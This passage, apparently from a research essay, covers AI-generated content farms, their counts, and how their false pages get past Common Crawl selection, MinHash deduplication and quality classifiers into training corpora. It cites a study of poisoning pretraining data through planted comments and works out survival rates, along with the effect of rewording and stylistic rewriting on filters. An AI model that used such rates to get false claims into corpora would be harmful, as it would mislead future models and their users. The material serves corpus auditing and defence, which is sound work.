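The ratings in this study aren't independent of one another, so the true figure is different, but the result is fragile. The result may also have little to do with the text. Clinics and doctors' offices ran 39 per cent of the non-optimised pages in the search results, while the largest group of optimised pages, 36 per cent, came from commercial providers such as drug companies. The members of the public mostly explained their expertise ratings by talking about who ran the site or wrote the page.

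The librarians gave optimised pages almost the same score for accuracy as the others, 69.4 against 71.0. They based these scores on impressions from screenshots and did not check each page's claims against medical evidence, but the results still don't support the idea that optimised pages are generally false. The searches were for common diseases, about which hospitals and health ministries publish a great deal. Someone who searches for a nonexistent season has no comparable official source.

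### Counting sites that AI writes

Since chatbots became common, most attempts to count content farms have looked for AI-written text. NewsGuard began with 49 sites, which Sadeghi and Arvanitis (2023), in *Rise of the Newsbots*, described as almost entirely the work of AI. In March 2026 the tally was 3,006. A site has to meet four conditions, which Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, set out:

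- AI clearly produces a substantial part of the content.
- There is strong evidence that it goes out without much human oversight, such as a chatbot's error messages left in the articles.
- An ordinary reader could take it for the work of journalists.
- The site doesn't clearly disclose its use of AI.

NewsGuard now finds candidate sites with Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, and its analysts then remove the false positives. Sadeghi and colleagues say that false claims often start on such sites, but a site can meet all four conditions without publishing anything false. A site whose staff invent release dates without using AI could not be listed.

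*He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that the tally had reached 3,749 by July. That is about 190 new sites a month since March, well below the 300 to 500 that NewsGuard had reported, though the July figure may already have been out of date.

Jean-Marc Manach, a journalist at the French news site Next, has found about 15,000 such sites in French alone, according to Jordaan's article. He checks how many articles an author publishes, whether that author exists, who owns the site, and which other sites share its owner or advertising account. He also looks for features common in chatbot writing, such as heavy formatting and lists of frequently asked questions. He doesn't use automatic detectors because he thinks they make too many mistakes.

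His count is four times NewsGuard's, which covers sixteen languages, but French publishers are probably not that much more active than others. Fewer than 300 publishers launched more than three quarters of the sites on his list, and about 100 of them run more than twenty each, so identifying one owner can add dozens of sites. Both counts are of sites, and the number of businesses behind them is far smaller.

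Many of these sites weren't made for searches. Manach says that their owners at first aimed mainly at Google Discover, a feed that recommends articles to people who haven't typed anything. An audience study announced in *Les sites d'information générés par l'IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026), from the online publishers' association GESTE, covered 232 of the sites, drawn from those that did well in Discover or that Microsoft's MSN portal recommended. They reached 23 million people in April 2026, nearly 40 per cent of the French. Google supplied more than 60 per cent of the traffic, but GESTE doesn't separate searches from Discover. The French figures are therefore much weaker evidence that people produce cheap AI text in response to search demand than that such text attracts readers, for which they are good evidence.

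### From lists of sites to samples of the web

The number of sites on a list depends partly on how hard somebody searched, so researchers need a sample to learn how common such sites are. In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) took fifteen pages from each of 117,069 English-language sites in Common Crawl. An AI-text detector called Binoculars scored every page, and a second program used the spread of each site's fifteen scores to decide whether AI had written most of the site. The program wrongly flagged about one in 800 sites from 2014, when people still wrote nearly everything.

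AI had written most of the text on 7.3 per cent of the sites archived since 2020. The share was 2.0 per cent among sites that first appeared in late 2022 and 20.9 per cent among those from early 2026. He and Govindan treat these figures as minimums, because the detector misses text from newer models. When they made 67 sites with the website builder Wix after its overhaul in September 2026, the detector caught none of them.

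They also came closer than the other studies to measuring what searchers see. In 2025 they searched Bing for 10,000 titles from the advice site wikiHow, and for 43.8 per cent of them at least one of the top ten results led to a mostly AI-written site. Bing ranked these sites almost as high as the others. In the Common Crawl sample, nearly 80 per cent of the mostly AI-written sites had a clear financial motive, compared with 60 per cent of other sites, and they were less likely to offer subscriptions or newsletters. This supports the idea that content farms earn their money from single visits. One group of eighteen sites, which shared an advertising account, used a method similar to Demand Media's. The group had published more than 290,000 posts, with each site devoted to a narrow subject such as eggs.

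Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, counted pages instead of sites, and in every language. Their main difficulty was detector error. If a share p of pages contains AI text, and a detector catches a share s of those and wrongly flags a share f of the others, then it flags

p·s + (1 − p)·f

of all pages. At f = 0.05 it would flag one page in twenty even if AI had written nothing. The researchers estimated f partly from pages archived before 2022, when almost anything a detector flagged had to be a mistake, and s from texts of known origin. They let both vary with factors such as language. After this correction, about 24 per cent of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was 27.5 per cent on the sites with the fewest important links to them and 11.6 per cent on the best connected.

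Most of those pages don't belong to content farms in any useful sense. The poorly connected sites include a rabbit breeder in Sweden and a dog-walking service in Louisville. The 24 per cent would also include a price list that a dog walker had tidied up with a chatbot.

### Has anyone checked the facts?

Manach has seen one SEO professional publish thousands of articles a day, some with false claims that supermarkets were selling carcinogenic meat. Such cases show that AI-written sites can be badly wrong, but they don't show how often this happens.

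Researchers at Imperial College London, Stanford University and the Internet Archive studied the accuracy of AI text on the web. They sampled English-language websites and found that about 35 per cent of new ones were at least partly AI-written by mid-2025, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. Human fact-checkers reviewed claims from AI-generated pages, heise online's *Study* reports. FlowingData's *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026) quotes the researchers' finding of no statistically significant evidence that more AI text makes the web less accurate.

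This is useful evidence against the assumption that AI text is mostly false, but a general sample can easily miss a rare kind of error. Suppose that one new site in a thousand only publishes announcements of payments and television seasons that don't exist. Even if every claim on those sites were false, they would lower the average accuracy of new sites by at most a tenth of a percentage point, and detecting that would take a very large sample.

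FlowingData suggests that the owners of these sites publish whatever text the model gives them, and that the text is mostly correct. That is plausible for an article on boiling eggs. But if an owner asks for an article on the release date of a season 3 that doesn't exist, the request already contains the mistake, and the model may repeat it.

None of these studies measured the accuracy of pages that answer queries about nonexistent things. Studies of false presuppositions compared people's questions with Wikipedia articles or Reddit replies. Studies of spam collected search results, but for queries about things that exist, such as anvils and epilepsy. It is therefore unknown what share of the search results for a third season of *Rebelde* say that there is one.

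Bevendorff and colleagues' method would work for this with different queries, such as release dates for a few thousand cancelled shows. Reading the pages would take the most time, and somebody would have to decide what to do with an article like Bobby's, where the promise of the payment appears only in the headline.

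## How many content-farm pages reach training corpora?

Google's penalties don't apply in Common Crawl, and many developers rely on it. Burns (2026), in *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data*, cites a Mozilla Foundation report on 47 language models, 64 per cent of which used at least one filtered version of the archive. For GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, the archive supplied more than 80 per cent of the training tokens. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

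### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.10 billion pages from 33.6 million registered domains. Nearly a quarter of the pages, 479 million, were at addresses that no earlier crawl had visited.

Common Crawl picks pages to download from a list of addresses, which its programs find through links and sitemaps, the lists of pages that site owners publish for crawlers. Sebastian Nagel of Common Crawl explained the procedure in his reply to Thrush's *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project* (2022). Each address has a score that depends on links. Common Crawl adds a little to the score for every day since it last downloaded the page, and more if it has never downloaded it. It subtracts points if it no longer finds links to the page, or if the page was missing the last time it tried to download it. It then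 takes the addresses with the highest scores, up to a limit for each site. A content farm that publishes new pages every day benefits from the bonus for new addresses.

Well-connected sites get more places on the list, as Nagel confirmed in answer to Stegrell's *Mixture of questions* (2023). The measure is called harmonic centrality. For a site x it is

H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x)

where the sum runs over all other sites y, and d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from y to x. A site that links directly to x adds 1, a site two links away adds a half, and a site with no path to x adds nothing.

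Common Crawl (2017) described the resulting ranking as less influenced by spam, as a hypothetical example shows. If a spammer sets up 1,000 sites that link to a content farm, those sites add 1,000 to the farm's centrality. If ten million sites can reach a newspaper in three links, a single link from the newspaper to the farm puts all of them within four links of the farm, which can add 2.5 million.

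The ranking still lets in many obscure sites. Visokay and colleagues sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank, another link-based measure. In August 2026, the two lowest tiers contained 99 per cent of domains and 70.5 per cent of the pages with enough text to analyse. A content farm would also rank well if many other sites linked to it.

### From web page to text

Common Crawl stores pages as HTML, and each developer turns them into a corpus a little differently. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe how they built FineWeb, an open English corpus of 15 trillion tokens. They extracted each page's main text using a program that drops most menus and other boilerplate. They then removed pages whose addresses were on a blocklist of adult sites, and kept a page only if a language classifier scored it at least 0.65 for English. Next, they applied rules about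 quality and repetition, removed duplicates and applied some further filters.

Quality rules aside, the *Rebelde* page should pass the early steps because it is in English, isn't pornographic and has its claim in the main text.

### Why reworded copies survive duplicate removal

Duplicate removal looks more promising, since content farms copy one another. FineWeb uses MinHash, which estimates how similar two documents are. It breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words. The similarity s is the number of distinct runs that appear in both documents, divided by the number that appear in either.

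The sentence "Rebelde season 3 will arrive on Netflix in July 2024" has ten words and so six runs of five consecutive words. If another site writes "land" instead of "arrive", five of the six runs change. The two sentences then share one of eleven distinct runs, so s is about 0.09, although they make the same claim.

To avoid comparing every pair of documents in full, MinHash reduces each one to 112 numbers, in 14 groups of eight. Any one number matches between two documents with probability s. The program treats the documents as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group, and the chance of that is

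1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

This is 77 per cent when s is 0.75, but only 5 per cent when s is 0.5.

If a writer copies a whole page and replaces one word in ten at random, a run of five words survives with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59. The similarity between the two pages is then 0.59 / (2 − 0.59), about 0.42, and the chance of detection is just over 1 per cent. If the writer replaces one word in twenty, the chance is about 30 per cent. Detection is somewhat more likely when many versions are in circulation, because FineWeb's program also groups two documents if each is a duplicate of a third. But if a chatbot writes ten articles about the same release date, they will probably differ from one another in much more than one word in ten. Although the articles about Google's imaginary "Perspective" update shared the same three pillars, duplicate removal would keep them all if each writer had used different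 sentences.

Deduplication removes copied pages more often than newly generated ones. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) notes that MinHash is very good at finding templated pages, including placeholder search-engine text that appears on many sites. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, studied text that opponents of AI generate to trap or mislead crawlers, and found some of it in Common Crawl. One website reused a small stock of pages under many addresses, and removing duplicates cut its 179 archived pages to 55. Two other sources generated new text for each address or request, and lost only 16 of 525 pages. One of the generated pages reached FineWeb.

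A page can also enter a corpus again through a later crawl. When building FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 of their crawls, but models trained on the result were hardly better than before. This removed 90 per cent of the text in a crawl from 2013. A model trained on the remaining 10 per cent did worse than one trained on the removed text, and the remaining text contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. The researchers therefore removed duplicates only within each crawl, so a false release date that stays online for a year can be in FineWeb once for every crawl that collected it.

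*FineWeb2* (2025) describes a companion corpus for other languages. Its developers did remove duplicates across all crawls, but they recorded how many copies of each document they found and used the counts to decide which documents to repeat in training.

### A content farm in Slovak

The most detailed count of a content farm in a training corpus is for Slovak. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) audited the 26,470,482 Slovak documents in FineWeb2, which come from 96 crawls between 2013 and 2024. They gave a language model tools for querying the corpus and asked it to find systematic faults, without hinting at what kind to expect. The model could read up to 300 documents. A native speaker then labelled samples of what it found.

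The model identified the same farm in all three runs. The farm used two domains from Firebase, a free Google hosting service, and accounted for 1,408,437 documents, or 5.32 per cent of the corpus. Its pages averaged 1,011 words, against 438 for the whole corpus, so they held 12.3 per cent of all the words. The farm was almost absent before 2022. It made up 38.7 per cent of the Slovak documents in one crawl from early 2023, but only 0.39 per cent in the last crawl. A corpus that combines all the crawls still contains the pages from the peak.

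Duplicate removal had no effect on the farm documents. The average one belonged to a group of 1.00 similar documents, counting itself, so MinHash had found practically no near-copies.

Šuppa and colleagues also tried stricter thresholds. They required each document to have a higher language score, belong to a group of at most two similar documents, and be identified as Slovak by three other language-identification programs. 86.6 per cent of the farm's documents passed, compared with only 52.0 per cent of all other documents. Using these thresholds for FineWeb2 would have raised the farm's share of the corpus from 5.3 to about 8.6 per cent.

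The 5.32 per cent includes everything on the two Firebase domains, some of which may be legitimate. The native speaker labelled 19 of the documents without knowing where they came from, and judged 74 per cent to be junk or not properly Slovak. The rate among 25 randomly chosen documents was 8 per cent. With so few labels, the true rate for the farm could be between 51 and 88 per cent, which would put its bad pages at 2.7 to 4.7 per cent of the corpus.

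The farm's pages were clearly built to attract searches. Its host names combine random letters with phrases such as the Slovak for "how to get rich" and "job vacancies". The text is keyword filler assembled from scraped fragments. One page starts with words about buying coins, describes a key ring for small children that can hold sweets, and then switches to a Czech notice about JavaScript. The farm is good evidence that search spam can get into a corpus in bulk. But its pages hardly stay on one subject long enough to make a claim, so they do little to show that such spam teaches a model any particular falsehood.

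A smaller farm in the same corpus is more like the *Rebelde* page. It has 73,835 documents, mostly health and lifestyle articles that seem to be machine translations from Russian, on domains that look hijacked. Each article is fluent and keeps to one subject. The native speaker labelled 14 of them and found fault with only one, so Šuppa and colleagues do not list the farm among their confirmed defects. But the speaker was judging language and usefulness, not checking medical facts, so this kind of audit can't detect a well-written page that is wrong.

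The corpus may contain more content-farm pages. An additional run with a stronger model produced two further candidate groups: 903,273 documents that looked like machine translations on the Slovak subdomains of foreign sites, and 473,571 documents from other content farms. Together they would make up another 5.2 per cent of the corpus, but nobody has labelled them.

The Slovak figure can't be applied to English. Slovak has about five million speakers, so there is less honest text and a single large farm can make up a larger share of the total. The farm may also have had English pages, since some of its host names are Scandinavian, but the audit didn't cover them.

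The amount of spam in Chinese corpora varies widely. In *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) sorted the vocabulary of 11 open corpora by subject. They classed meaningless fragments and terms connected with pornography, gambling, online games and video sites as pollution. Among terms of three or more characters, the polluted share ran from 0.50 per cent in the cleanest corpus to 83.38 per cent in the worst. The cleaner corpora were mostly those whose developers had used selected Chinese sources or filtered for quality. These figures are shares of vocabulary in use, not of pages, and they provide little evidence about false claims. The list of polluted terms also includes harmless phrases such as "watch online".

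### False text on other people's pages

A content farm publishes its own pages, but false text can also get into a corpus through the comment sections of ordinary sites. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often this would work. The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4 per cent of them. To avoid posting on real sites, they replaced comments in the downloaded copies with their own short questions and answers. They then ran the pages through the text extraction and filters of Dolma 3, another open corpus.

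Extraction preserved 71.9 per cent of the planted comments, and 5.5 per cent of the pages concerned passed the filters. A separate step for removing duplicates made no difference. The chance that a comment gets from a crawled page into the corpus is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13 per cent of crawled pages. That is probably a little high, because it assumes that anyone can post wherever there are comments, and some sites require an account.

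The calculation is different for a whole page on a content farm. The owner doesn't need anyone else's comment section, so the factor of 0.034 disappears. Extraction programs look for a page's main text, which on a farm is the article itself, so 0.719 rises to nearly 1. Only the filters are left, and if a farm page were no more likely to pass them than the pages with planted comments, its chance would be 5.5 per cent, about 40 times as high as a comment's.

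An English farm page should be even more likely to pass the filters. The 5.5 per cent figure reflects three stages. The rules on length, repetition and so on passed 28.8 per cent of the pages, the English filter passed 40.4 per cent of those, and the quality filter passed 47.1 per cent of the pages that remained. Without the loss at the language stage, the chance is roughly 14 per cent. The filters also score a comment together with the page around it, whereas a farm's owner controls the whole page.

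These odds depend heavily on the corpus. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran 1,904 unfiltered pages from Common Crawl through copies of three pipelines. FineWeb's pipeline kept 8.7 per cent of the pages, and the pipeline of C4, an older open corpus, kept 15.3 per cent. DCLM's, which relies on a trained quality classifier, kept 0.2 per cent, or about four pages. In the sample, 28.1 per cent of pages were in English. If all the pages kept were in English, the three pipelines kept about 31, 54 and 1 per cent of the English pages, respectively.

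Those figures are averages across all kinds of pages. No one has measured the rate for pages about things that do not exist.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this on planted claims that favoured one company over another, and about two-thirds survived.

### Looking for eHow

Few published studies count the pages from known content farms in open training corpora. Most audits of these corpora looked for other things. Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, searched 5.8 million Common Crawl pages for hate speech and sexual content. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) ranks the 25 largest websites in C4, a list that includes Google's patent collection in first place, Wikipedia and several newspapers. Even the patents make up less than 0.05 per cent of C4, according to *What's In My Big Data?* (2023),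 so a content farm could have many pages there without ranking near the top.

Articles from Demand Media's eHow were still getting into the DCLM training corpus long after Google had demoted the site. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026), which was not a study of content farms, sampled 980,000 of the corpus's how-to pages across 14 topics and extracted 351,162 sets of instructions. Under home and hobbies, eHow supplied 183, about half as many as wikiHow. Under health, 63 came from Livestrong, another Demand Media site, and 42 from HubPages, where members of the public publish articles and share the advertising income.

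These numbers aren't shares of DCLM, because the sample includes only how-to pages and gives each topic equal weight. A language model had also discarded any instructions that couldn't achieve their goal, so an article like "How to Set Up a Pony Ride with No Ponies" could well be in DCLM but missing from the count. And a site's name doesn't always identify the publisher. The home-guides section of SFGate, a San Francisco news site, supplied 787 sets of instructions, more than four times as many as eHow, and the address doesn't show who produced them.

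Counting by site would not have revealed the Slovak farm either. Its 2,851 hosts had an average of 494 documents each, so a typical host held about 0.002 per cent of the corpus. Ranking sites by number of words can also hide those with many short pages. The site with the third most pages in C4 is an obscure Russian one, and *Paloma* (2023) reports that none of its pages remained after researchers removed those with fewer than 200 words.

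In 2023 the Washington Post published a tool for looking up any site in C4. Willison used it to look up his blog, which ranked 106,649th, with 189,767 tokens. Anyone with a list of content farms could look them up the same way, but C4 comes from a single crawl in 2019, before content farms began to use chatbots.

The developers of the leading models do not publish comparable data. Penedo and colleagues write that developers often treat their choices about training data as trade secrets, and that OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers. According to Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, the operators of such crawlers do not disclose what they download or what they keep. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether these companies remove content farms more thoroughly than the makers of open corpora do, or collect more of them to begin with.

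## Why do quality filters let fluent false pages through?

The makers of open corpora publish their filters, so anyone can estimate how a given page would fare. An invented example is "Glass Harbour Season 3: Release Date, Cast and Plot", a page about an equally invented drama that Netflix cancelled after two seasons. The page has 600 words under six headings. It contains the sentence "Netflix has confirmed season 3", a release date of 14 March, a bulleted list of eight actors and a guess at the plot. It ends with frequently asked questions, the first of which is "When is season 3 of Glass Harbour coming out?" A chatbot wrote the page, so the spelling and grammar are correct.

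### Rules about form

Many developers start with rules that DeepMind drew up for Gopher, a language model from 2021. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, list the usual limits. A page fails if, for example:

- it has 50 words or fewer
- it has more than one symbol for every ten words
- less than 80 per cent of it is alphabetic
- at least 90 per cent of its lines are bullet points
- at least 30 per cent of its lines end in an ellipsis.

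The *Glass Harbour* page is well within these limits. At 600 words, it could contain 60 symbols and still pass, and if it has 40 lines, its eight bullet points make up only 20 per cent. Gopher's rules also remove pages that repeat lines or phrases too often. These rules are probably the most likely to catch a content farm, since writers who want to rank for "Glass Harbour season 3" tend to repeat it. But a chatbot can easily vary its sentences. C4's rules work on single lines and delete leftover code and boilerplate, so they might remove the site's menu and make the article look better.

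Stricter limits wouldn't solve the problem. Li, Zhou and colleagues found that the usual limits would keep only 12.7 billion of their 39.1 billion English pages. They would remove valuable pages on mathematics and science, because formulas contain few letters. With relaxed limits, the researchers kept 34.2 billion pages. The *Glass Harbour* page consists of ordinary words in ordinary sentences, so a limit strict enough to remove it would also remove most newspaper articles.

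*MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish language model, also reports that rules don't remove text that is grammatical but worthless, such as gambling pages, advertising and SEO text. The model's developers trained a classifier to remove such text.

### A filter that compares pages with good answers

A classifier learns from examples how to sort things into classes. The classifier for the DCLM corpus learned from about 400,000 texts, half of them positive examples and half negative (Li, Fang and colleagues, *DataComp-LM*, 2024). The positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by chatbots, and from high-scoring posts on the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. The negative examples were random web pages that had already passed a set of rules, and nobody had judged them to be bad.

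The classifier uses a program called fastText, which represents words and pairs of neighbouring words as lists of numbers. It averages these over the page and turns the average into a probability that the page belongs with the positive examples. The developers then keep the highest-scoring tenth of pages.

Whether a page is true has almost no effect on such a score. Changing "Netflix has confirmed season 3" to "Netflix has cancelled season 3" makes the sentence true, but it changes only one of the page's 600 words and two of its 599 word pairs.

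Other features matter more. The questions at the end and the full sentences that explain something probably raise the page's score, while the list of actors probably lowers it. Chatbot prose may also raise it, because so many of the positive examples are chatbot answers. DCLM contains only pages from before 2023, when the web had little chatbot text, but developers can apply the same filter to newer crawls.

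Yu and colleagues found a false presupposition in a quarter of the questions on the Reddit forum. The best replies often correct the mistake, so the positive examples include some good corrections. A classifier that works with word pairs can learn how such replies are worded, but not which ones are right.

### Do answers get through more easily than news?

*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes DCLM's positive examples as mostly instructions, questions and answers rather than encyclopedic prose. If DCLM's filter favours pages written as answers, it may also favour false answers.

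Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, measured which kinds of page it favours. They used a large language model to label web pages by topic and format, and trained small classifiers to do the same for a corpus of 200 billion tokens. They then selected the 30 billion tokens that scored highest on DCLM's filter, and did the same with the filter for FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational pages. These are some of the shares, in per cent:

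| Kind of page | Before filtering | After DCLM's filter | After FineWeb-Edu's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 8.1 | 8.8 | 1.6 |
| News articles | 9.0 | 3.9 | 6.7 |
| Organisations' own news, such as press releases | 3.4 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Frequently asked questions | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Spam and advertisements | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

DCLM's filter more than doubled the share of text from lists of frequently asked questions and more than halved the share from news. It kept 15 per cent of the text overall, so roughly 35 per cent of the text in question lists got through, compared with 6.5 per cent of the text in news articles and less than 3 per cent of organisations' own news. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) similarly reports that a classifier trained on the same kinds of examples gave a probability of zero to many well-written,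 informative pages. The classifier may have learned to treat the format of a news article as a sign of low quality.

This could make a data void worse. Suppose ten false pages about *Glass Harbour* consist of questions and answers, while five newspaper articles report the cancellation. At those rates, the filter would keep an average of 3.5 false pages and 0.3 true ones. False pages would outnumber true ones by two to one before filtering and by more than ten to one afterwards.

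The page counts are invented, and a page with only a few questions at the end might be classified as a news article or a blog post. Topic and format also explain only part of what the filter does. When Wettig and colleagues copied the filter's mixture of topics and formats but picked pages at random within each, they got only 35 per cent of the filter's improvement on benchmarks.

Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) describe another test in *GAPERON*, a report on a family of French and English language models. They hid 35 test questions with their answers among 99,965 web pages and ranked everything with several classifiers. Of the questions, 25 came from MMLU, which covers school and professional subjects, or GSM8K, a set of maths problems, and DCLM's classifier ranked all 25 in the top 5 per cent. The researchers suggest that this classifier favours short questions with direct answers.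 But exam questions differ from pages about release dates in both vocabulary and form, so it is still only an inference that the filter favours false pages of this kind.

### A score for educational value

FineWeb-Edu is a selection of 1.3 trillion tokens from FineWeb, less than a tenth of the whole. Its makers had a large language model, Llama 3 70B, give sample pages a score from 0 to 5, and trained a much smaller model to predict these scores for the rest. The instructions for scoring award one point for each of the following:

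1. some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements
2. some educational content, even if it is superficial or badly organised
3. coherent text that suits teaching and introduces key concepts from school curricula
4. clear and consistent text for children, much like a textbook chapter
5. outstanding teaching material with detailed reasoning and nothing off the subject.

The usual cut-off is 3, and the *Glass Harbour* page would probably score 0 or 1 because a television schedule isn't a school subject. This filter therefore works much better than DCLM's against false release dates, and it cuts the share of entertainment pages by four fifths. But it would probably also reject a truthful report of the cancellation, so it would do more to keep the subject out of the corpus than to make the corpus accurate about it.

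False pages on more serious subjects have a better chance of passing. A page called "How Does the New Relief Payment Work?" might explain what a tax authority does and how Congress passes a spending bill, then announce a payment that Congress never approved. It could well get three of the five points because it is coherent and introduces concepts from a civics course, and none of the points depends on whether the page is accurate.

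The small model can also take in only 512 tokens at a time, or somewhat under 400 words. The *Rebelde* page contradicts itself about whether the third season is out. A contradiction like that can't lower the score if it comes after the first 512 tokens.

### The same facts in the style of Wikipedia

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested how far style alone can change a page's score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* They took 100,000 pages from FineWeb and had a language model rewrite each one like a Wikipedia article. The model had to keep all the facts, add none, and stay within 10 per cent of the original length. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. One person's account of a cup of chocolate and rose tea went from 0.52 to 2.76, just short of the cut-off, after the rewrite changed "I" to "a user" and added a heading.

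According to the paper's summary, rewriting would reverse the filter's decision for about 7 per cent of pages. In the detailed results, the figure was 6 per cent for FineWeb-Edu's classifier with a cut-off of 3, and just over 7 per cent for a similar classifier from Nvidia. With a cut-off of 4, FineWeb-Edu's figure was about 1 per cent. Most pages score so far below the cut-off that a change of style can't raise them above it.

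Some of the rise is reasonable, because the instructions reward good organisation and a well-organised page is easier to learn from. But both versions were supposed to contain the same facts, so where the decision changed, style must have been the main reason. This helps content farms, which can ask a chatbot for encyclopedic prose from the start.

The large language model's scores may be too high. When three students rated each of 100 pages using the same instructions, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those from Llama 3.1 70B. However, the researchers had picked these pages from those whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap could be smaller for ordinary pages.

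### Why developers use these filters anyway

The filters remove a lot of spam, and models trained on the remaining text do better on benchmarks. In Wettig and colleagues' comparison, FineWeb-Edu's filter cut the share of spam and advertisements by about three quarters, and DCLM's cut it by more than a third. The researchers also trained models with about 1.4 billion parameters and gave them nine tests. The average score was 51.6 per cent for text that had gone through only rules and duplicate removal, compared with 54.2 per cent with FineWeb-Edu's filter and 55.1 per cent with DCLM's.

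Li, Fang and colleagues compared DCLM's classifier with several other filters, including one that kept only the top fifth of pages by PageRank. The PageRank filter might have removed many content farms, because important sites seldom link to them. But it lowered the model's benchmark score from 27.5 to 26.1, while DCLM's classifier raised it to 30.2, on a scale where random guessing gets 0 and a perfect model gets 100. A developer who chooses filters by benchmark scores would therefore pick the classifier, which uses word pairs, over PageRank, which uses links.

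The obvious explanation for the improvement is that classifiers find text resembling the good examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, argue that this is mostly wrong. An ideal classifier would give a page x the score

s(x) = g(x) / (g(x) + w(x))

where g(x) is the probability of such a page among the good examples and w(x) its probability in the web crawl. A page that is three times as likely among the good examples as in the crawl gets 0.75. One that is equally likely in both gets 0.5, however typical it is of good text. The score therefore rewards a page for being unlike the rest of the web as well as for being like the good examples.

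The researchers trained models on increasingly selective portions of a web corpus. With most sets of good examples, stricter selection improved the models' answers to school science questions. But beyond a certain point, the models usually got worse at predicting the good examples, which shouldn't happen if the selected text were becoming more like them. In another experiment, the researchers made a set of good examples large enough to train a model on. A model trained directly on this set got 50.1 per cent of the questions right. A model trained on pages selected by a classifier that used the same set as its good examples got 53.8 per cent.

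They conclude that the main benefit comes from removing bad text. That is a good reason to use a classifier on a corpus full of garbled pages and keyword lists, like those of the Slovak farm. The only thing wrong with the *Glass Harbour* page is its claim, so it isn't bad text in this sense.

Some of the improvement could be an illusion if the filters select pages that contain the test questions. Godey and colleagues found 24 per cent of MMLU's questions word for word in OLMo 2's training data, which includes DCLM, but only 1 per cent in the data of the model's predecessor. Li, Fang and colleagues had earlier deleted the overlaps they could find and trained again. The MMLU score rose from 51.8 to 52.7, so leaked questions probably don't explain most of the gain.

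But these benchmarks are bad at revealing false beliefs about things that do not exist. Every MMLU question has a correct option, and the subjects include anatomy and college physics. In HellaSwag, another common test, the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text. A model that believes season 3 of *Glass Harbour* exists loses no points on either. If a developer used these tests to compare a filter that removed every false release date with one that kept them all, the scores would hardly differ.

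### Can a labelling model check the facts?

A developer could include accuracy directly among the criteria for judging pages. The classifier built by Li, Zhou and colleagues gives every page nine separate scores, including coherence, logic and helpfulness, but none directly for accuracy. Godey and colleagues included accuracy when they had Llama 3.1 70B grade 500,000 English and French pages as low, medium or high quality. Accuracy comes first in the model's instructions and covers correct facts, credible sources and the absence of misinformation. The other criteria are clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and usefulness.

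The model gives each page one overall grade, so a page's other qualities can offset a false claim. The *Glass Harbour* page would do well on clarity, coherence and grammar, and a fan might well call it useful.

The model can also use only the text of the page and what it learned in training. It could detect the contradiction in the *Rebelde* page without any information about the show, and it could reject a page that puts Paris in Spain. It might also have learned that Netflix cancelled a famous series. But few pages report the cancellation of an obscure one, and the model may have learned from the same false pages it is supposed to grade. If the news came out after its training ended, the model cannot tell a real announcement from an invented one.

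Running this model on billions of pages would be too expensive, so Godey and colleagues trained a much smaller one to predict its grades and used that for most of the corpus. In a test on 10,000 pages, the smaller model gave the same grade as the large one 81 per cent of the time and rarely confused low grades with high ones. Like FineWeb-Edu's classifier, it uses only the first 512 tokens of a page. A model this small can store few facts about cancelled television shows, so it probably learns what accurate pages tend to look like, for instance that they name their sources. A content farm can imitate this by writing "according to Netflix".

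These are reasons for doubt, not test results. Someone could settle the matter by running Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's experiment in reverse, changing a fact on each page while keeping its style, and checking whether the grade falls.

A filter can take accuracy into account and still be competitive. When Godey and colleagues compared small models, those trained on FineWeb-Edu did about as well on benchmarks as those trained on the tenth of their English web corpus that their own classifier rated highest. Their finished models did worse on benchmarks than most others of similar size. They think the choice of filter contributed to this, but they also list other possible causes, including their training code and frequent changes to the data mixture. In the first phase of training, 29.5 per cent of the text came from FineWeb-Edu and 7.5 per cent from the English pages that their own classifier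 had selected. About four fifths of the English web text in that phase therefore came from FineWeb-Edu, whose filter doesn't assess whether a page is true.

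## Does repetition in training data make a model believe a false claim?

Even if the *Glass Harbour* page and a few hundred like it got past the filters, they would be a tiny part of the text that a model learns from, so it isn't obvious that they would change what it believes. Researchers first studied this question by asking finished models about popular misconceptions. More recently, they have added known amounts of false text to training data and measured what changed.

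### Falsehoods that people repeat

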